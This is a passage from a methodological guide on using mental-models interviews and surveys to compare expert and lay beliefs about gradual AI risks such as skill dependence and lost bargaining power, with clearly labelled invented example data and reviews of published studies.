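Once the coding is reliable, the team can sort the differences between lay people and experts. *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems* (Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues, 1999) summarises how the 1992 radon paper sorted what people said into misconceptions, beliefs that were correct but not particularly relevant, beliefs that were correct but imprecise, background beliefs, and value judgments. To decide what to do next, though, it helps to start from the diagram and distinguish five differences.

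| Difference | Invented example from the benefits office | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing node | An officer never mentions what it would cost to withdraw the software | Explain the factor |
| Missing link | She mentions lost practice and unnoticed errors but does not connect them | Explain how one leads to the other |
| Misconception | She thinks the software passes every doubtful claim to a person, and it doesn't | Correct the belief |
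| Belief too vague to use | "AI is making us all lazy" | Ask what she means, in this interview or the next |
| Concern the experts omitted | "Some claimants can't read well, and a screen won't notice" | Ask the experts whether to add a node |

The first two differences are both gaps, but they need different explanations. Someone who has never heard of a factor needs a description of it, while someone who knows both facts but hasn't connected them may need only a sentence linking them.

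Some correct beliefs need no response because they do not affect any decision. Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, gives the example of the belief that radon's decay produces lead. Value judgments, such as "A machine shouldn't decide whether someone eats," do not belong in the table either.

Guesses are harder to code. One man in Gibson's study wondered whether taking oil out of the ground caused the big earthquakes around the Pacific, by releasing pressure and letting the plates move. He ended with "I don't know." Gibson and colleagues present this among the more outlandish beliefs that interviews can uncover, but he was asking a question, and pumping fluids out of the ground can set off earthquakes, though generally much smaller ones. A coder should mark a guess as tentative, because answering someone's question calls for a different message than changing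 their mind.

### Three scores for a transcript

Researchers also summarise how close a person's account comes to the experts', with measures that go back to the early radon work. Teams calculate them in different ways, and these definitions suit a diagram made of links:

- **Completeness** is the share of the expert diagram's links that the person mentions.
- **Accuracy** is the share of the person's causal claims that are correct, out of those that the diagram allows a coder to judge.
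- **Specificity** is the share of those correct claims that are precise enough to match a particular link.

Suppose an officer makes eight causal claims, and the team scores them against the 11 links in the worked diagram's two chains. Four claims match links, two are right but too vague to place, one contradicts the diagram, and one is about something the experts left out. Her completeness is 4 out of 11, or 36%. The diagram covers seven of her claims and six of those are right, so her accuracy is 86%. Four of those six are specific, so her specificity is 67%.

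Someone who makes a single correct claim has perfect accuracy but a completeness of 9%. A talkative person will usually score higher on completeness than a quiet one who knows as much. Completeness also gives every link the same weight, although knowing that repairs reduce radon matters far more than knowing most of the other links to a householder deciding whether to test.

### Ecologists and Pennsylvanians on ecosystems

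Lazo and colleagues compared how experts and lay people think about ecosystems, and their study shows how much the result depends on coding choices. The radon researchers had started with a diagram by a single physicist, and other experts agreed with it. Ecologists agreed less readily on what an ecosystem is. In a first discussion among five professors, the ecologists pointed out that a worm's ecosystem is small, while a migrating duck's can span North, Central and South America.

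The researchers wrote the terms from that discussion on cards and asked six university ecologists, one at a time, to arrange the cards, add or remove some if they wished, and draw the connections. The last ecologist got blank cards, to check whether the printed terms had produced the answers, and the result was similar. The consensus model included every concept that at least half of the six had used. No earlier study had suggested a cut-off, but most concepts fell well above or well below 50%, so a somewhat different cut-off would have changed little.

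To study lay beliefs, the team held four group discussions and then interviewed 32 residents of central Pennsylvania for 45 minutes to two hours each. The interviewer asked them to list the parts of an ecosystem and sort them into groups. The team built a consensus lay model from the diagrams of the first nine interviews, again with a 50% cut-off, so a concept had to appear in at least five of the nine.

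Both models divided an ecosystem into a few large parts. Every lay person included some version of at least three of the four categories life, earth, air and water. The ecologists divided each part further, for example from communities into species, populations and single organisms. Lay people generally knew that the parts affect one another and that a disturbance to one can upset the whole, but not how or why. Lazo and colleagues found no lay belief that contradicted the expert model.

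They also counted words in all 32 transcripts, after merging words such as "linked," "connected" and "interacts" into one category.

| Word or category | Times used | People who used it (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Things | 215 | 28 |
| Water | 164 | 27 |
| Relationships among the parts | 94 | 23 |
| People | 86 | 22 |
| Humans | 46 | 11 |
| Processes | 36 | 6 |

The rarity of "processes" probably reflects the biggest difference between the groups. The individual ecologists insisted on processes such as nutrient cycling, but the consensus diagram showed mainly components, so comparing only the two diagrams would understate the gap. The absence of misconceptions may also come from the questions, because people who are listing and sorting parts have few chances to make a false claim about causes.

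The researchers treated "people" and "humans" as different words and ran a factor analysis, which groups words that tend to occur in the same interviews. "Humans" fell into a group with animals and plants, while "people" fell into a group with "life." The researchers read this as a sign that respondents thought of people separately, but it might only reflect which word each respondent preferred. The analysis used 16 words and 32 interviews, too few for much confidence in any grouping. Writing a definition for each code would have made the researchers decide beforehand whether the two words meant the same thing.

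Gibson and colleagues asked about causes more directly, interviewing geologists and residents of three villages in Devon and Cornwall about what lies underground. Participants could draw on a white one-metre cube with an aerial photograph of the area on top. The geologists used several faces of the cube, while the residents used only one. Residents often spoke of water and flooding, which the researchers drew as lay-only nodes in a combined diagram. Many also imagined that water travels through the ground in underground rivers, which the researchers considered a misconception. The interviews began during a winter of severe floods, which may explain some of the residents' interest in water.

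In a follow-up questionnaire, 78.9% of respondents agreed that "water naturally forms channels underground in order to flow through rock." Only 228 people answered out of 5,214 households, so the figure is a poor estimate for the villages as a whole. The statement also did not name a type of rock. Water does dissolve channels in limestone, so a respondent thinking of a cave would have been right to agree. When another question asked whether water can flow through solid rock, many people wrote that it depends on the rock. Coders who call a belief a misconception should be able to identify the part of the expert model it contradicts and the conditions under which that part holds.

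### Twenty invented interviews about the town hall

The worked diagram has two chains that start from handing tasks to AI. Suppose a team has interviewed 20 residents and coded 11 links in those chains, leaving out 1 → 2, which belongs to both, and the two links into the final outcome. All the numbers below are invented.

| Link | The belief in plain words | People who mentioned it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
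| **Dependence** | | |
| 2 → 3 | When AI does the task, people practise it less | 12 |
| 3 → 4 | People who practise less lose the skill | 14 |
| 4 → 5 | People without the skill cannot check AI or do without it | 6 |
| 5 → 6 | This makes it expensive to stop using AI | 4 |
| 6 → 2 | So the town hands over even more next year | 3 |
| **Lost leverage** | | |
| 2 → 7 | AI does work that people used to do, so there are fewer jobs | 17 |
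| 7 → 8 | Firms and the state then rely less on people's work and taxes | 4 |
| 8 → 9 | People whom nobody relies on have less bargaining power | 2 |
| 9 → 10 | Institutions respond less to people with less bargaining power | 1 |
| 10 → 11 | Such institutions do not make the rules on AI that people want | 5 |
| 11 → 2 | Rules decide how much work AI gets next year | 7 |

With 20 people and five dependence links, there were 100 possible mentions. The team found 39, so the group's completeness on dependence is 39%. On lost leverage, it is 36 out of 120, or 30%. Nearly half of those 36 mentions are of the link to job losses, which most people have seen in the news. Without that link, completeness on lost leverage is 19 out of 100, or 19%.

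Most people know the beginning of each chain and few know the later steps, though a headline from these numbers might be that the public understands dependence on AI better than lost leverage. If the team applied the 50% rule from the ecosystem study, the consensus lay model would contain three links: AI takes over tasks, people lose practice and then skill, and separately there are fewer jobs. Neither chain would reach the point where people can no longer change their minds about AI.

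That consensus model leaves out a lot that some residents know. Together, the 20 people mentioned all 11 links, but each mentioned fewer than four on average. The M-Tool paper cites research in which the pooled models of different groups were closer to the scientific account than any single group's model. A score for the average resident and a score for the whole group therefore measure different things, and the team should decide which it needs. For a leaflet that people read alone, it needs the score for the average resident.

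The totals also depend heavily on individuals. Replacing one interviewee who mentioned none of the six leverage links with one who mentioned all six would have raised the leverage score to 35%. Chance in who was interviewed could easily produce the nine-point difference between the chains, but not the difference between 17 people and one person.

### What silence can mean

Only one of the 20 interviewees connected bargaining power with how institutions behave. The other 19 may not know that governments pay more attention to people whose cooperation they need, but they may also have left it out for other reasons.

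Interviewees may leave out a concept because it seems too obvious to mention. Ecologists divide an ecosystem into living and non-living parts, but the Pennsylvanians seldom did, and Lazo and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason. An officer who has been through a strike may leave out bargaining power for the same reason.

People can also know something without knowing the expert term for it. Half of the Norwegians in the COVID-19 study never used the terms "droplet," "airborne" or "contact transmission," but they described how spitting, hugging or touching spreads the virus. A coder who searched the transcripts only for these terms would have recorded knowledge gaps that did not exist.

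A short interview may not give people time to recall everything they believe. The M-Tool researchers interviewed 30 Tanzanian fishers about why the stock of Nile perch had changed, in sessions that averaged under nine minutes. The same fishers then built a diagram on a screen from 15 pictures of possible causes. The diagrams were more complex than the interview answers, though similar in content. This is good evidence that the interviews missed some beliefs. But the pictures showed the fishers ideas they might not have thought of themselves, and because the interview always came first, they had already had time to think about the subject.

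Some people prefer not to think about a subject. When Gibson asked a Cornish villager what she would find if she dug straight down, the woman replied, "I don't know. I don't want to know." A leaflet with more facts might not help her much.

The stage of the interview helps separate these cases. If someone does not mention bargaining power in the open part, the coder has learned little. If the interviewer then asks what makes an employer listen and the person talks only about being polite and persistent, the coder has better reason to think the link is missing. Teams should report two counts for each link, one for the open part and one for the whole interview. In the invented data, perhaps 16 of the 17 people who mentioned job losses did so before any directed question, while six of the seven who mentioned rules on AI might have done so only when the interviewer asked what they would change.

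### Scoring against other experts

The 30% for lost leverage assumes that the worked diagram is right. Some experts would reject links 8 → 9 and 9 → 10. They might argue that elections and courts protect people whether or not the economy needs their work, and that Norway's oil wealth did not make its government ignore its citizens. The team can score the same 20 transcripts against these experts' diagram.

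The two rejected links were the ones residents mentioned least, so removing them takes away only three actual mentions but 40 possible ones. The score becomes 33 out of 80, or 41%. Residents now appear to understand lost leverage about as well as dependence, which scored 39%, although their knowledge hasn't changed. The three mentions that counted as knowledge under the first diagram now contradict the experts and could count as misconceptions.

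The result is sensitive to other choices as well.

| Standard for lost leverage | Links that count | Mentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked diagram | All six | 36 of 120 | 30% |
| The same, without job losses | Five | 19 of 100 | 19% |
| Rival experts | 2 → 7, 7 → 8, 10 → 11, 11 → 2 | 33 of 80 | 41% |
| Rival experts, without job losses | 7 → 8, 10 → 11, 11 → 2 | 16 of 60 | 27% |
| Rival experts, without dead ends | 10 → 11, 11 → 2 | 12 of 40 | 30% |

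The last row follows from the rule that every node in the diagram should lie on a path to something the audience cares about. Once the rivals delete 8 → 9, job loss no longer leads to the outcome in their diagram. They might keep the job-loss node because unemployment matters in itself, or they might remove it, which returns the score to 30%.

A gap compares what people said with a chosen standard, so a percentage means little unless the standard appears next to it. Counts for single links depend less on that choice. Whichever experts are right about bargaining power, 17 of the 20 residents mentioned job losses and one mentioned the link from bargaining power to responsive institutions. Publishing these counts lets readers who trust other experts calculate their own scores.

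The expert standard used to judge interviews can change, as it did during the pandemic. When the Norwegian researchers interviewed people in early 2021, the public health institute named droplets as the main route of infection and described airborne spread as insignificant. Many interviewees disagreed, thinking either that the virus spread mainly through the air or that several routes mattered equally. They were wrong by the standard of the institute's web pages. Health agencies have since given airborne spread much more weight, and a coder rereading the same transcripts today would judge some of those answers to be better than the expert model.

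The same scientists can also set different standards for different purposes. Bostrom reports that women and younger scientists tended to endorse more cautious models of how harm rises with dose for policy than for science. An expert who draws the diagram of lost leverage for a town council may likewise include a link she would leave out of a journal article, so the team should tell its experts what the diagram is for.

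*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of studies that used the method, notes that researchers may start out assuming that experts and the public differ enough to justify a new communication, which may not always be true. The town hall's team could reasonably decide not to write a leaflet if it found that residents knew most of the links relevant to their vote, judged against every diagram that a serious group of experts would defend.

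## What studies of AI experts and the public have found so far

Nobody seems to have published a full application of the mental models approach to slow AI change. On 4 December 2026, two searches of a preprint archive and one of the open web found no study comparing expert and lay accounts of dependence or lost leverage. The searches did not cover medical databases or news, so they may have missed one.

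Researchers have done parts of a mental models study of AI risk. Barrett and Baum drew influence diagrams of a sudden AI takeover, and Field describes structured interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had around 100 AI experts explain their views on AI risk. Other studies use the phrase "mental model" for something else. In *RiskLens* (2026), a trial of a tool for exploring past AI incidents, participants drew "mental model diagrams" before and after using the tool. The diagrams show how each participant would assess a product's risks, not what they think AI causes.

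Most of what we know about lay beliefs comes from studies with other purposes, and few of them asked people how they think one thing leads to another.

### Two comparisons of mental pictures

In the NIST interviews, which covered AI in general, Jensen and colleagues found that experts and the public saw AI in much the same way but described it slightly differently. Both groups repeatedly explained AI in terms of humanness, meaning the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent actors. Both also talked about ethics, mainly by describing AI as something that people make and use.

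People can share a theme and still disagree about causes. A retired teacher and a machine learning researcher might both say that AI reflects its creators, but the teacher might mean that a programmer was prejudiced and the researcher that the training data was skewed. The protocol had hardly any questions about causes, so this difference would appear in the transcripts only if someone brought up causes unprompted. Recruitment may also explain some of the agreement, because most of the 25 members of the public had a degree.

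*Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models* (Ho and Goh, 2025) examines how the public and technology developers in Singapore think about the risks and benefits of AI in self-driving cars. Of the studies found in the searches, it is the closest to the mental models approach. However, self-driving cars are a poor guide to how people think about slow change, because a crash happens at a known time and place and is easy to picture. Developers also have a stake in how risky their cars seem, so a team that copied the design would want to include some experts who don't build the product.

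### What Germans and AI researchers expect

The most detailed ratings come from a German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), which asked the public and academic AI experts to judge 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. The final version appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The preprint's abstract gives 1,110 members of the public, but its analysis uses the 1,100 who remained after the researchers removed incomplete and careless answers. Of the 119 experts, 77 came from Germany, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

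Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (+25 against +13), less risky (+19 against +35) and more beneficial (+15 against −5). Both groups gave negative average ratings for overall value, and the public's was lower (−20 against −4).

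The averages mix trivial statements with grave ones, so single statements say more about slow change. These figures are from the preprint.

| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +46 | +49 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 | −18 | −13 | +15 |
| makes society lazy | −4 | +27 | +10 | +38 |
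| is influenced by an elite | +52 | +28 | +57 | +45 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| independently drives automobiles | +60 | +69 | −11 | +36 |

Each participant rated only 15 statements, so each statement has about 232 ratings from the public but only about 25 from experts. Answers varied so widely that a gap of less than roughly 25 points on a single statement could easily be due to chance. The gap on jobs is well below 25 points, and the gap on elite influence is close to it. The gaps on laziness and human control are larger than chance would usually produce.

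Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, a news account of the study, wrote that citizens had high expectations of existential threats. The table only partly supports this. The public leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control, but on average it thought the destruction of humanity unlikely. The experts thought it even less likely.

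Petrova also describes an exploratory analysis that sorted the statements into two clusters. One contained supportive systems, such as health monitors and tools for city planning, which both groups generally approved of. The other contained systems that act on their own and dominate people, for instance by making political decisions or determining warfare, and the public quickly saw these as a severe threat. Software that drafts letters for a benefits officer would probably belong with the supportive systems. If so, dependence would arise from AI that people like, and a survey of their fears could miss it.

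Brauner and his co-authors concluded that experts give risk less weight than the public does. They first compared people, which shows whether those who see more risk in AI overall also value it less. Perceived benefit had about three times the weight of perceived risk in the experts' overall judgment of AI, and about twice the weight in the public's. They also compared statements, which shows whether developments seen as riskier are valued less. Here risk had almost the same weight in both groups (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), so the comparison of people supports their conclusion much better.

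Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people less worried about it. Experts in the study by Brauner and colleagues saw less risk than the public did, but the researchers cite other work in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. They add that their ratings capture quick feelings about imaginary futures more than considered judgments, and that they did not ask people for their reasons. For example, both groups expected self-driving cars but were 47 points apart on the risk, and the ratings don't explain why.

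### What American surveys add

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 11,004 American adults about AI at work. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, 62% thought AI would have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Similarly, in the German ratings, the public thought AI was likely to destroy many jobs but rather unlikely to threaten their own careers. Half of that sample was over 51, though, so some could expect to retire before AI affected their jobs.

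In the worked diagram, even people who keep their jobs lose bargaining leverage once an employer could replace them. But someone who expects to stay employed may conclude that the whole subject concerns other people.

Pew also surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) summarises the results as they appear in Stanford University's annual AI Index. The public was less optimistic than the experts in nearly every area, with the widest gaps on medical care, schools, jobs and the economy. The gaps were narrow in areas tied to trust and social cohesion, where optimism was low in both groups.

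The direction of these gaps is not in doubt, but accounts of their size differ. Rossi gives 30 points for jobs, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* has a larger figure in its headline. Pew's own tables are the best source for the exact number.

The magazine article also reports a survey about the years to 2035, in which 53% of US adults and 36% of AI experts expected AI to harm people's ability to reflect on their own thinking. For decision-making, the figures were 48% and 30%. As in the German ratings on laziness, the public expected more damage to people's abilities than AI experts did. This difference is not good evidence of public ignorance, because AI researchers don't specialize in how people keep or lose skills. A psychologist who studies practice would be a better judge.

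### Failures that people notice

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) tested whether people recognize the risks of generative AI, rather than how much they worry about them. They wrote 24 short scenes in which a fictional chatbot called Waso goes wrong. In one, someone running a trivia night asks it for African countries that start with K. In another, a cook asks for recipes without nuts because a friend is allergic. Each scene illustrated one of 12 kinds of failure, such as invented facts, poor data or malicious use. The researchers randomly assigned 960 American participants to the scenes.

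Unlike the rating studies, this one had something like an expert standard, because eight specialists in responsible AI judged which failure each scene showed. Although the scenes were short invented stories, these judgments led the researchers to revise the answers for six of the 24, relabeling two and accepting more than one plausible failure for the other four.

Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the chatbot's answers, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developers' choices, such as how they collect and use data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can be good at using AI and still not know about harmful practices in how companies develop it. Participants also named a wide range of risks when given a concrete scene, although earlier research had suggested that many people know only a few.

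The study's design limits what it can show about slow change. The researchers left out AI's demand for resources as a kind of failure because it tends not to show up in a single use of a chatbot. Dependence and lost leverage would be left out for the same reason. A scene in which Waso drafts a letter well shows no failure, although an officer may lose her skill after a thousand such letters.

### How Americans reason about AI, according to FrameWorks

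The most detailed description of lay reasoning about AI is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about social issues and advises advocates on how to discuss them. The report describes four "cultural mindsets", or assumptions so familiar that people seldom notice them. FrameWorks notes that one person can hold several conflicting mindsets. A mindset is broader than a mental model, but both concern how people connect things.

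People see AI as an innovation and technology as a tool that makes life easier, so they assume its purpose is good. They think of chatbots and assistants, and often do not realise that many of AI's most harmful effects come from systems that score people or predict their behaviour for public bodies.

People see AI as opposed to humankind. They worry that it will take jobs and that relying on it will make people "dumber, lazier, and less able to hold human relationships". This view also makes it hard for them to notice the people who design AI, run it and interpret its results.

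People think of AI mainly as a consumer product, even when public services use it. They expect money to buy quality, and they see AI as a luxury that some can afford and others can't.

People regard AI as objective and more accurate than humans. When it does harm, they treat the harm as an exception and blame whoever used it instead of the technology, the companies or the market. They therefore want to control the individual culprits and underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

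The last of these is the most problematic for slow risks. The dependence chain in the worked diagram does not require anyone to misbehave, so a resident looking for a culprit would not find one and might conclude that there was no problem.

FrameWorks built on interviews with the public, experts and advocates that it published in 2021, so some of its description may predate ChatGPT. The 2026 brief does not report how many people reasoned in each way, so it is better evidence that these mindsets exist than of how common they are. Its standard of comparison also differs from the one in the worked diagram. FrameWorks compared public thinking with the message that specialists in AI's social effects had told it to convey, which was that AI reproduces social bias and needs regulation. Nobody asked those specialists to draw the path from job loss to weak bargaining power.

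### How FrameWorks tested its messages

The institute next tried out ways of explaining AI. Its methods supplement counts 8,255 participants between December 2022 and August 2024.

| Part of the research | People | What they responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Video interviews, December 2022 | 50 | Metaphors for bias in AI, such as an amplifier or a rigged game |
| Pilot survey | 250 | Five short definitions of AI |
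| Three survey experiments | 7,867 | Short messages, compared with a group that read none |
| Six discussion groups, August 2023 | 36 | Definitions, values and real-life examples |
| Video interviews, August 2024 | 50 | Two ways of presenting AI as a public issue |

These parts add up to 8,253, which is a trivial slip, but the dates are a bigger problem. The FrameWorks Institute dates the survey experiments from July 2022 to March 2023, so they would have begun before the testing did. It also says that it used the discussion groups to refine the messages for these experiments, but the groups met in August 2023, after the experiments had supposedly ended. At least one of these dates must be wrong. This matters because people who answered before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 had a different idea of AI from those who answered a year later.

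In the pilot, participants rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as something that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Understanding improved afterward, and 21% of participants said that their idea of AI had changed. Because every participant read a definition, it is unclear how much their answers would have changed just from seeing the questions twice. The later experiments had a comparison group.

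Two of the definitions worked best, and both made people less inclined to think of AI as sentient. In the first, AI is a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The second adds that AI lacks the awareness or consciousness that humans have.

In discussion groups and interviews, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over human societies. After they read that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control. This statement seems to have reassured them more than the definition of AI as data processing that came before it. The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to give the definition first and then add the statement about consciousness.

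This result is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. FrameWorks doesn't report how many people changed their minds, and describes them only as "seemingly reassured". Some participants may have dropped the subject because the text they were given contradicted them, and might have returned to it a week later.

### Was the fear of takeover a misconception?

FrameWorks says in its brief that the definition helps to correct the idea of AI as an intelligent being that poses an existential threat, and it welcomes the shift away from "unrealized dystopian concerns". It wants people to think about biased policing and unfair insurance decisions, and sees such fears as a distraction.

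Specialists who take loss of control seriously would not accept that classification. In May 2023, as Field recounts, many of the most notable people in AI signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The safety researchers in his survey mostly rejected the claim that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The argument for loss of control depends on a system's goals and abilities, not on whether it feels anything, so "AI is not conscious" could be true without weakening the argument.

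Other experts would agree with FrameWorks. The academics in the German study rated AI as unlikely to escape human control within ten years (−24) and even less likely to have its own consciousness (−52).

A coder using the mental models approach should split the belief that "AI is waking up and will want power" into a claim about consciousness, which many specialists on both sides would call wrong or at least unsupported, and a claim about control, which they dispute. When FrameWorks corrected the first claim, people also gave up the second, because they had lost one bad reason for it and had not heard the better ones.

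The reassuring message also has a mixed effect on beliefs about slow change. It encouraged the belief that humans have some say over AI, which people need in order to believe that rules can limit how much work AI gets. But the message does not specify which humans. Every AI system in a country could obey its owner while workers and voters lost their power over the owners. FrameWorks also noted that stressing AI's lack of human qualities might strengthen the belief that it is objective and free of error. An officer who believes that will see less reason to check its drafts.

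### A hypothesis about the missing links

We can guess from these studies how lay people's beliefs would compare with the worked diagram, but none of them was designed to examine this, so interviews would need to test the guess. The invented interviews in the coding example followed a similar pattern, but they are not evidence for the guess.

| Links in the worked diagram | Does the public probably hold them? | Basis for the guess |
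|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks, so there are fewer jobs (2 → 7) | Yes | German ratings, Pew's survey and FrameWorks all point the same way |
| People practise less and lose skill (2 → 3 → 4) | Probably, in a vague form | Fears of laziness and weaker thinking, with no evidence on practice |
| People without the skill cannot check AI, and withdrawing it becomes costly (4 → 5 → 6) | Unclear | No study asked |
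| Firms and states rely less on people, who lose bargaining power (7 → 8 → 9) | Probably not | No study asked, and the mindsets point elsewhere |
| Institutions then respond less to people (9 → 10) | Probably not | The same |
| Rules on AI decide how much work it gets (11 → 2) | Some do | Li's participants called on governments to act, while FrameWorks found weak support for regulation |

The link from AI to job loss is well supported, since three separate projects in two countries found it with different methods. The link to lost skill is weaker than it looks, because the claim that AI makes people lazy is about character, while the cause in the diagram is lack of practice. A hardworking officer who never decides a claim unaided would lose her skill too. If residents think the cause is laziness, they will expect conscientious staff to keep their skills.

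One reason to think people lack the later links is that the mindsets would direct their attention elsewhere. A person who sees AI as a consumer product will ask who can afford it, and may not ask who can still go on strike. A person who blames bad actors will look for a greedy boss, but according to the diagram, even a decent employer has less reason to listen to workers it could do without. The study of chatbot failures offers a loose parallel, because its participants saw what appeared on the screen and often missed the earlier causes. The parallel may not hold, because lost leverage is an effect that arrives years later.

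The hypothesis also has an obvious weakness. None of the 71 German statements mentions bargaining power or a state's need for its citizens' work and taxes, so respondents had no chance to express beliefs about either. The essay on the method in Issues in Science and Technology reports a robust finding that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and that the error grows with the difference in their backgrounds. Researchers could make this error when they guess at warehouse workers' beliefs from survey tables.

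Fifteen open interviews could seriously weaken the hypothesis. If five or six people said, before being asked any directed question, that employers or governments will listen to people less once they need them less, the guess about the later links would be wrong.

### Evidence that people already worry about concentrated power

Several findings suggest that the public is more aware of power than the table implies. The German public leaned towards expecting that an elite will influence AI, and rated the risk at +45, close to their rating for job losses. They disliked the prospect about as much as the experts did, with an overall value of −40 against the experts' −44. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary of the NIST interviews, both groups raised the profit motive behind AI and the danger that it will worsen social inequality. The same review of earlier research notes that people trust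 AI more in their private lives than when companies and governments use it.

People also seem to take up the idea quickly. FrameWorks showed some participants a message saying that a handful of powerful companies control AI and the data behind it, and that this harms poorer communities. Participants then proposed remedies such as openness about data and better regulation of the industry. Their responses show that the idea makes sense to them, but not whether they had it before reading the message.

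Public views on responsibility are also mixed. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. The emphasis on individuals fits the mindset about bad actors, but the emphasis on governments fits less well with FrameWorks' claim that people underestimate the need for public rules.

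People can worry about elites and still miss links in the lost-leverage chain, because the belief that "AI is influenced by an elite" is about who controls the technology, while the chain is about why whoever controls it would need everybody else less. A resident may be certain that billionaires run AI and still expect a strike by council staff to work as well in ten years as it does today. That resident would probably support breaking up the large AI companies but see no urgency in a clause that keeps a minimum number of trained officers.

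It is also unclear who people thought the elite were when they rated that statement. They could have meant company owners, politicians or the engineers who write the software, and each would call for a different remedy. The best guess from the present evidence is that many people think a few will hold power over AI, and that fewer connect this with their own work and taxes.

### What ratings leave for interviews to find out

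Ratings have some advantages over interviews. They showed that the public is more worried than AI researchers about laziness and estimated the difference, which twenty interviews could not have done. Ratings also reach people who would never agree to an hour-long interview, and everyone responds to the same wording.

These studies provide little evidence about how people's beliefs are connected. The German data are openly available, but few participants rated both of the statements needed to identify people who expect both job losses and elite influence. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements, so the chance of rating both is (15 × 14) / (71 × 70), or about 4%. That leaves about 46 members of the public and five experts.

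If those 46 people did tend to rate the two statements alike, the ratings would not show why. Some might believe that job losses strengthen the elite, and others that the elite causes the job losses. Others might be pessimistic about AI in general and rate every bad outcome as likely. The quickest way to tell these cases apart is to ask a person who has just mentioned job losses, "How does that come about?" and "What happens then?"

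## Surveying how common each belief is and how it changes

One of the 20 invented interviewees in the town hall study connected people's bargaining power with how institutions treat them. Even if the team had picked the 20 at random, the share of the town that would mention this link could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. A team that can fit only three points in a leaflet needs a more precise estimate, so it gives a confirmatory survey to several hundred people.

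### Why the interviews come first

A questionnaire written straight from the expert diagram could save a team weeks, but Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that it may leave out beliefs that matter, or ask about them in words that respondents find hard to understand. In HIV research, a few interviewees had mistaken ideas about how to use condoms. The survey that followed found that these mistakes were common, even among people who otherwise knew a lot, and that those who made them were more likely to have unsafe sex. Experts writing the questions alone might not have thought to ask about them. Later surveys can miss new beliefs in the same way, so they need new interviews too.

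### Turning a link into a statement

The simplest survey item is a statement that respondents mark true or false. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer this to multiple choice, where the options give people more clues to the right answer. Each statement should contain one cause and one effect, in interviewees' own words, such as "rusty" instead of "deskilled."

After marking each statement true or false, respondents say how sure they are, from 50% (just guessing) to 100% (certain). Together, the two answers give the probability that the respondent assigns to the statement being true, so "true, 90% sure" becomes 90% and "false, 90% sure" becomes 10%. This lets researchers distinguish firmly held mistaken beliefs from wrong guesses. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom also recommend addressing correct beliefs that people hold with little confidence.

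Asking for percentages doubles the number of questions, so some researchers use words such as "probably true" instead. But Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, point out that people interpret such words in widely differing ways. Researchers also disagree about offering "don't know." Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom worry that it lets people withhold weakly held beliefs. Dryden, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain in the Atmosphere*, included it to make clear that having no information was an acceptable answer. For links that few interviewees mentioned, the percentage scale seems the better choice, since people who don't know can answer 50% instead of leaving a blank.

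Here are four statements for the worked diagram.

| Statement | Link | Experts' answer | Score for "true, 90% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "An officer who stops deciding claims herself gets rusty, however hard she works." | 3 → 4 | True | Knows the link |
| B. "Once a town hall has handed its claims to a computer, it can never go back to staff deciding them." | 5 → 6 | False | Firm misconception |
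| C. "If computers did half the jobs in the country, the government would get less of its money from taxes on people's pay." | 7 → 8 | True | Knows the link |
| D. "Politicians take less notice of people whose work and taxes they don't need." | 9 → 10 | Disputed | No score |

For A and C, the team could count anyone who gives the statement a chance of 75% or more as knowing the link, anyone at 25% or less as holding a misconception, and everyone between as unsure. For B, it would reverse the scale. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the team should also publish the full spread of answers. D has no right answer, so the team would report only how many people agree, disagree or are unsure. It could still check whether people who agree are more likely to support a rule on trained staff.

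Statement A separates lost practice from laziness, which existing opinion surveys about AI combine. Statement B, about the town hall, is similar to the belief that radon permanently contaminates a house. Experts would say that going back is slow and expensive, but a resident who thinks it is impossible has little reason to vote for a rule once the software is in place.

All four statements are gloomy, so a resident who dislikes AI could call them all true and get A and C right. Dryden and colleagues found this pattern in a postal survey of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Among the 69 people who blamed climate change mainly on human activity, 54% wrongly thought that aerosol spray cans were a significant cause, compared with 22% of the 41 who blamed natural causes. The first group probably made this mistake more often because the statement sounded like something an environmentally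 minded person should agree with.

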